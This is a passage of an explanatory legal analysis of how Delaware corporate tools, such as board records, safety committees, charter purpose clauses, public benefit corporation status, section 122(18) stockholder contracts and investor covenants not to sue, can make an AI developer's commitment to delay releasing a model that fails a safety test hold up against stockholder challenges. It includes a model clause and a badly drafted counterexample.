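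Boeing's $237.5 million settlement, which followed 346 deaths, is the best guide here to what an oversight suit might cost. Insurance often covers much of such a settlement, so directors may pay little themselves. The company's own losses from fines, customers' lawsuits and lost sales could be far larger.

If a release would earn $330 million and an accident would cost the company $5 billion, the release loses money on average once the chance of an accident exceeds about 6.6%. Directors who studied the test results and honestly put the chance at 2% would probably not be liable even if they were wrong, but directors who told staff not to show them the results probably would be.

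## How to draft a commitment that survives a challenge

A safety commitment can fail because a stockholder defeats it in court, or because the company's own directors drop it once it becomes expensive. Careful board minutes help a lot with lawsuits but don't stop the next board from releasing the model. A trust that elects the directors can restrain the next board, but investors may pay less for stock in a company they cannot control.

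The table lists the main tools in rough order of how hard they are to undo.

| Tool | Legal basis in Delaware | Who can undo it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board record | Section 141(a) and the business judgment rule | It covers only one decision | Directors' time |
| Written policy | Section 141(a) | The board | Testing staff, and liability if the company misdescribes what it does |
| Board committee | Section 141(c) | The board | Expert staff and slower launches |
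| Charter purpose clause | Sections 102(a)(3) and 102(b)(1) | The board together with a stockholder majority | A rule that may become outdated |
| PBC status with a specific benefit | Sections 362 and 365 | The board together with a stockholder majority | Regular reports, and doubts among some investors |
| Mission-only clause | Sections 102(b)(1) and 141(a) | The board and a stockholder majority, plus anyone with a veto | Uncertain validity |
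| Outside holder of board seats | A special class of stock, which section 242(b)(2) protects | Usually nobody without the holder's consent | More expensive financing and fewer possible buyers |

### What a board can do without a stockholder vote

A good board record defends directors against claims that they were careless or forgot the company's interests. In an ordinary corporation, it should connect the delay to long-term value, as the first set of imagined Meta minutes did. Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, argues that directors who can plausibly make this connection already have much of the freedom that founders seek from unusual legal structures. PBC directors should also record which public interests they considered, as Wachtell Lipton advises in its memo on the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

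A record that looks like an excuse will not help defend the commitment. If the minutes for five models contain the same paragraph about reputational risk, a plaintiff will call it boilerplate.

A written policy lets directors decide what will trigger a delay before they know which model will fail or how much revenue is at stake. A stockholder will therefore find it harder to argue that the directors invented the danger for selfish reasons. The policy can also name the person who must stop a release, which matters if a test fails the night before a launch.

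But the company can rewrite its own policy. Rost found that developers revise their commitments unilaterally, and that when one weakens its standards, the others have a commercial reason to follow. *AI Governance*, an essay by the investment fund Variant, points out that OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A board can require notice and published reasons for every change, but a later board can repeal that requirement too.

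Section 141(c) lets a board delegate most of its powers to a committee of directors, including the power to stop a release. This helps if the chief executive's bonus depends on the launch, because directors without that interest can decide. A committee that regularly reads test results also makes an oversight claim much harder to win.

But the full board can usually dissolve the committee or replace its members. Part-time directors without staff will also depend on the managers they are supposed to check. Sharma proposes that a company promptly tell the responsible committee when managers bypass a safeguard, and that the board decide the consequences in advance.

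### What goes into the charter

Every Delaware charter must state the company's purpose. Most allow any lawful business, but section 102(a)(3) lets a charter add express limits. *New Enterprise Associates v. Rich* (Laster, 2023) gives the example of a company whose only purpose is to run a river ferry. Its directors cannot close the ferry and build a toll bridge, even if the bridge would make more money.

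An AI developer's charter could likewise allow any lawful business except releasing a model that has failed a specified test. If a hedge fund objected to the delay of a failed model, the directors could then answer that they had no power to release it. Laster also explains that the craigslist case does not rule this out, because craigslist's charter had no such clause and its directors had only announced that they were pursuing a philanthropic purpose.

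A charter limit may rely on a test that seems demanding today but is useless in two years, and the board cannot change the charter without a stockholder vote. Section 102(d) partly solves this by letting most charter terms depend on outside facts, including a decision by a named body. The charter could refer to the safety committee's latest published cyberattack test, but the committee could then publish an easier one.

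Laster notes that acts outside a narrow purpose can be void, which might worry customers who had paid for the model. Section 124 reduces that danger, but it also lets a stockholder ask a court to stop a forbidden act. A campaigner who owns stock could therefore use the clause to try to block a release.

PBC status gives directors a safe harbor when their balancing decisions are informed and disinterested. How much this helps a safety commitment depends partly on how the charter words the public benefit. Variant complains that most companies choose benefits that no fact could contradict. Veeva, a software company, promises to make the industries it serves "more productive," and the egg producer Vital Farms includes "bringing joy to our customers." Variant suggests a benefit that a court could check, such as deploying frontier models only after a named safety evaluation. Directors would still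 have to weigh that benefit against stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct.

Shareholders can abandon PBC status by majority vote unless the charter requires a larger one. Variant cites a 2024 study in which the law professor Jens Dammann examined all 19 PBCs then trading on U.S. markets. Only four required a larger vote to weaken their mission. Thirteen of the other 15 required a larger vote to change other parts of their charters, so their lawyers knew how to write such a clause.

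The Court of Chancery let the advertising company The Trade Desk reincorporate in Nevada by a simple majority vote because the company's two-thirds rule did not mention such a move. A clause that protects a safety commitment with a two-thirds rule should therefore expressly cover mergers, conversions and reincorporation in another state.

OpenAI's mission-only clause goes further than ordinary PBC status, but no court has ruled on whether it is valid. In its May 2025 letter, Not For Private Gain also asked for enforcement powers that nobody could later dilute.

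An ordinary corporation may be able to adopt a mission-only clause too. Laster has suggested in two cases that its charter could redirect directors' duties much as the PBC statute does. Liptrap (2024), in *Delaware Chancery Weighs In on Maximizing Shareholder Value*, thinks Laster is probably right, but notes that neither case depended on the point, so other judges need not follow him. As support, Liptrap observes that the Delaware Supreme Court did not call the profit duty mandatory when it discussed mandatory rules in a 2021 case, and that the legislature did not correct Laster when it amended the statute in 2024. These are weak arguments, since courts and legislatures leave many things unsaid.

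Some scholars argue that the public benefit corporation (PBC) would be pointless if an ordinary corporation could do the same thing. Liptrap replies that British law offers both an opt-out for ordinary companies and a separate form for social enterprises. He seems right, because a ready-made form saves money and helps investors know what to expect. A careful drafter would still add a fallback requiring directors to give safety as much weight as the law allows if a court strikes down the clause.

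### Giving board seats to an outsider

Anthropic's trust is one example of an outside holder that elects directors. Variant describes another, the foundation that controls the drug company Novo Nordisk. It holds about 77% of the votes but only 28% of the equity, and it cannot sell its shares. Under section 242(b)(2), a Delaware company generally cannot take away the special rights of a class of stock unless that class agrees. So if the charter gives the outsider's power to a separate class, other stockholders cannot vote it away on their own.

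Independent directors who defend a company's mission also need protection, so a charter should state who chooses them, what qualifies them and who can remove them. According to Variant, the directors who defended the social mission of Ben & Jerry's lost their positions in late 2025, after Unilever spun off its ice cream business as Magnum. Magnum decided they no longer qualified, although the wording of their veto had not changed.

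Weiss's more basic doubt is that outsiders often lack the leverage or expertise to resist founders and investors. An outside director might want to delay a launch but give in because a cloud provider that opposes the delay could cut off the company's computing power. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* adds that stockholders may sue trustees who harm the company but will presumably not sue those who allow unsafe but profitable strategies.

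Variant, a fund that invests in such companies, acknowledges that each of these controls can make it harder to raise money. It cites research showing that firms owned by foundations are about as profitable as comparable firms, take less risk and last longer. But a firm sound enough for a foundation to take over may have been likely to last anyway. Variant proposes adding the controls in stages. A founder would protect the mission in the charter at the start, then schedule an outside veto or outside control for a later event, such as a public listing.

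### Promises to governments, customers and rivals

Most safety promises to governments are not contracts. For example, several developers made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, and Rost found no forum where these developers must justify their safety decisions. A government that wants a firmer commitment when it buys a model could make payment conditional on the model passing a test.

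Sharma advises companies that buy AI to negotiate for notice when the developer materially changes a promised protection, as well as a right to have the problem fixed and, where feasible, a way out of the contract.

Suppose the developer in the release-delay example has promised each of 400 business customers a $2 million refund if it supplies them with a model that failed its test. Releasing the model would then cost $800 million in refunds, more than twice the $330 million in profit at stake. Even directors who cared only about money would choose the delay. But the refund has to be a reasonable estimate of the customer's loss, because courts do not enforce penalties.

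Directors cannot escape such a contract just because it has become expensive. In *New Enterprise Associates*, Laster sides with commentators who reject the idea that fiduciary duties let directors abandon a binding agreement. Directors who want a right to exit have to negotiate for it.

Promises to other developers carry antitrust risk, so they should cover shared tests and not release dates.

### Moelis and the limits on binding later boards

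A contract about a product is an ordinary use of the board's power, but one about who makes the board's decisions is more vulnerable to challenge because section 141(a) gives those decisions to the directors. Under a test from *Abercrombie v. Davies* (1956), a court asks whether the arrangement removes "in a very substantial way" the directors' duty to use their own best judgment. In 1998 the Delaware Supreme Court struck down a poison pill that newly elected directors could not cancel for six months.

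*Moelis* (2024) applied the test to an agreement between a company and a stockholder. When it went public, the investment bank Moelis & Company had agreed to get its founder's approval for 18 kinds of decision. Laster held that these approval rights and several other terms violated section 141(a) and were void.

The Delaware General Assembly responded within five months by passing *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code* (2024). The act added section 122(18), which lets a company make contracts with current or future stockholders "notwithstanding § 141(a)." The company can promise not to take a specified action, or not to take it without someone's consent. The board decides the minimum the company must receive in return. A court will not enforce a term that conflicts with the charter or would be illegal if included in it.

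A developer could use this section to protect a safety commitment. Suppose a safety nonprofit buys one share, and the company promises the nonprofit not to sell a failed model without approval from a panel of outside experts. The section covers approval by "one or more persons or bodies," so the experts would apparently not need to own stock. A later board could not cancel the promise on its own.

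If the board released the model despite the contract, the nonprofit would lose almost nothing and so could claim little in damages. The contract should therefore say that the nonprofit can ask for an injunction, which would only have to keep the model off the market.

The section covers only the company's power to make such a contract. A stockholder can still accuse directors of disloyalty for signing it, especially if they signed during a takeover fight. The experts' veto would be safer in the charter.

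The Delaware Supreme Court has since reversed the *Moelis* ruling because the plaintiff had sued too late, according to *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement* (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026). The court did not decide whether the founder's approval rights violated section 141(a).

*Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc.* (Laster, 2026) describes the new test the justices used. If a company could lawfully have reached the same result another way, such as through its charter, the agreement is effective until someone successfully challenges it, and a plaintiff who waits too long can no longer do so. The justices also found that the statute did not prohibit a charter from containing such approval rights, which helps a charter that gives an outsider a veto over failed models. A company that relies on a contract should publish it immediately, so that any objector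 has to sue early.

### Investors' promises not to sue

A private developer could ask its investors to promise not to sue over a safety delay. The leading case on such promises, *New Enterprise Associates*, concerned Fugue, a struggling cloud security startup. In 2021 new investors put in about $8 million. In return, earlier investors, including venture funds that had put in almost $39 million, promised not to sue over any future sale that met eight conditions. Fugue soon agreed to be sold for $120 million, and the funds sued.

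Laster did not strike down the promise. He relied heavily on a 2021 decision in which Montgomery-Reeves, writing for a majority of the Delaware Supreme Court, let sophisticated stockholders waive their right to have a court value their shares. The Fugue promise covered one specific kind of transaction. The experienced investors who agreed to it understood it, received something in return and could have refused.

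He still let the case continue, because such a promise cannot protect people who intentionally harm the stockholders, and the funds had alleged facts that suggested bad faith. He added that a broad waiver of all fiduciary claims would be a "non-starter." Even a narrow waiver would probably be unreasonable if applied to retail stockholders. Hinckley Allen's *Delaware Court Decision Highlights That Covenants Not to Sue in Drag-Along Provisions* warns that courts may also refuse to enforce one against employees who received stock as an incentive.

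For the release-delay example, the promise not to sue might cover "any claim that the company delayed a model by up to 90 days after it failed the published cyberattack test." That wording is specific enough to have a good chance of being enforced, but it would bind only the investors who signed it, and any other stockholder could still bring the derivative suit. It also wouldn't stop a claim that directors had deliberately abandoned stockholders' interests, which is the most dangerous claim against a cautious board in an ordinary corporation.

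Weiss calls these promises "court-tested." That is true, but the main test so far ended with the defendants still in court.

### A model clause for the release-delay example

A board could adopt the following clause as a policy, or stockholders could put a version of it in the charter.

| Part | Text | Attack it meets |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The company will not release a model that exceeds the published limit on its cyberattack test, or that has not taken the test. | The directors invented the danger afterward, or avoided the limit by skipping the test. |
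| Authority to pause | The chief safety officer must stop the release and tell the safety committee within 24 hours. The committee must review the pause within seven days, and at least every 90 days after that. | An officer gave up $3 billion alone, or the company shelved the model and forgot it. |
| Evidence for restarting | The release may go ahead when the repaired model passes the same test, run by people who did not build it and whose pay does not depend on the launch. | "Safety" was a pretext, or the builders marked their own work. |
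| Override | Two-thirds of the independent directors may allow an earlier release if they have read the results and believe in good faith that it is lawful and best for the company. | The clause takes away the board's judgment. |
| Record | Before a pause continues or an override takes effect, the minutes must state the test result, the likely costs of delay and release, the effects on long-term value and the public, and any conflict of interest. | The directors were uninformed, had a conflict or ignored the stockholders. |
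| Amendment | Any change needs 30 days' notice to every director and published reasons. It does not apply to a model that has already taken the test. | The board relaxed the limit to release a model it had seen fail. |

The committee takes over quickly because officers have less legal protection than directors. The two-thirds vote should be in the bylaws or the charter, since section 141(b) otherwise lets a simple majority of directors act for the board. At a PBC, the override would instead require directors to believe that an earlier release properly balances all three interests.

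Two lawsuits over stockholder agreements led to wording that could serve as a model for the override. The insurance company Goosehead agreed in a settlement that its board could act without its founders' consent if the directors "reasonably determine" that their fiduciary duties require it. Laster notes that the founders could sue over whether the directors' view was reasonable. This wording would work badly in a safety clause because it would encourage lawyers to claim that fiduciary duty requires a board to release a failed model, which it hardly ever does.

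After a stockholder sued, the insurance broker BRP voluntarily changed its arrangement and chose a simpler test. According to the Delaware Supreme Court's *BRP Group, Inc. v. Ruby Wagner*, BRP can act without certain stockholders' consent if its independent directors unanimously decide in good faith that the action is best for the company and its stockholders. The model clause takes the same approach but requires only two-thirds to agree, because a unanimity rule would let a single director keep an AI model off the market.

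In the example, the officer stops the launch on the day the test fails. The committee reads the results and the repair plan that week, records the $3 billion cost and continues the pause. About 90 days later, outside testers pass the repaired model, and it goes on sale. A hedge fund that sued would have to challenge both a limit the company had published before anyone knew the result and a decision by directors who had considered the cost.

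### The same promise, badly drafted

Suppose the company had instead published this:

> We will never release an unsafe model, whatever it costs our stockholders. Our chief executive will decide what is unsafe. This commitment is permanent.

It would fail in several ways, though it sounds stronger than the model clause. "Unsafe" has no definition, so a chief executive who wanted the $3 billion could call the failed model safe enough. If the chief executive ordered the delay, a stockholder of an ordinary corporation would quote "whatever it costs our stockholders" as proof that the company had abandoned stockholders' interests. Because the chief executive is an officer, an exculpation clause would not protect them against a derivative claim of carelessness.

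The promise doesn't specify when the model can go back on sale. If the model stayed off the market for two years, a claim of waste would begin to look plausible. The word "permanent" is also wrong, because the next board could quickly drop the promise. Investors who had relied on it might then accuse the company of fraud if they could show that its leaders never meant to keep it.

### Entrenchment, pretext and neglect

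A shareholder agreement that protects a safety policy from greedy investors can also keep bad managers in their jobs. Hiatt (2025), in *Potential Fiduciary Implications Presented by Shareholder Agreements Post-DGCL Section 122(18)*, notes that companies often use these agreements to preserve a favored stockholder's control after their share of the votes has shrunk.

Goosehead's history shows the danger. Even after selling their majority, its founders, Mark and Robyn Jones, and other early owners could veto major decisions, including the choice of chief financial officer, as long as they held 10% of the stock. In September 2022 the company named the Joneses' 30-year-old son chief financial officer, and the share price fell by more than 21% in one day, a loss of over $243 million.

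*The “Section 122 Revolution” and What to Do About It* (2025) objects to such vetoes on principle, arguing that they frustrate the corporation's purpose of putting capital to good long-term use. The objection is strongest when the veto covers everything. A founder who could block any release on "safety" grounds might refuse to approve a harmless model until the board renewed the founder's contract. Veto holders have much less to bargain with if they don't work at the company and can block only models that have failed a published test.

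Managers can also use safety to hide an ordinary failure. A chief executive whose new model is late and disappointing might blame the delay on safety. The test result is the best protection against this, because the commitment does not trigger a delay if the model passed. The conflict statement in the minutes helps prevent a different abuse, in which a founder delays a model and sends the waiting customers to another company the founder owns.

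The hardest objection is that a clause protecting restraint may also protect neglect. If investors promise not to sue over "any decision about the timing of a release," that promise would cover the board that delayed the failed model, but also a board that carelessly shipped it. A mission-only clause has a similar problem, since directors can defend a reckless release by saying that humanity needed the model. Drafters can avoid part of this problem by having investors give up claims about a pause that followed the clause but keep every claim about a release that broke it.

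One-sided protection can also cause delays that hurt people, such as patients waiting for a medical model. The regular reviews and the override exist partly for them. Weiss raises a broader concern that unusual structures may make it harder for careful companies to get the money and talent they need for responsible innovation, which would leave society worse off.

### What a listed ordinary corporation could adopt

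Alphabet or Meta could adopt the board record, the written policy and the committee at its next board meeting, and could just as easily put refund promises in new customer contracts. If its charter lets directors amend the bylaws, either company could probably add the two-thirds override to them without a stockholder vote.

A charter limit or a change to PBC status needs a stockholder vote. The founders could win that vote at both companies if they wanted to. At other companies, directors would have to persuade large funds, and the resulting commitment might be weak. Variant describes how the drug company United Therapeutics negotiated its public benefit with stockholders when it became a PBC. A lawyer who specializes in PBCs said the final wording could describe almost any biotech company.

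Some boards could try to avoid a vote by issuing a special preferred share to a safety nonprofit. Quinn Emanuel notes that Laster thought restrictions like those in *Moelis* might be acceptable in preferred stock. But stock exchanges restrict changes that reduce existing stockholders' voting rights, and investors would probably see the share as a takeover defense. Promises not to sue are unrealistic for a company with millions of retail stockholders. Letting an outside holder elect most of the board would be realistic only if a controlling founder agreed to give up power.

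That leaves most listed companies with a policy like the model clause, a committee that can stop a release, and customer contracts that make breaking the promise expensive. A new board could repeal the policy and dissolve the committee by majority vote, but it would have to honor the contracts until they expired.
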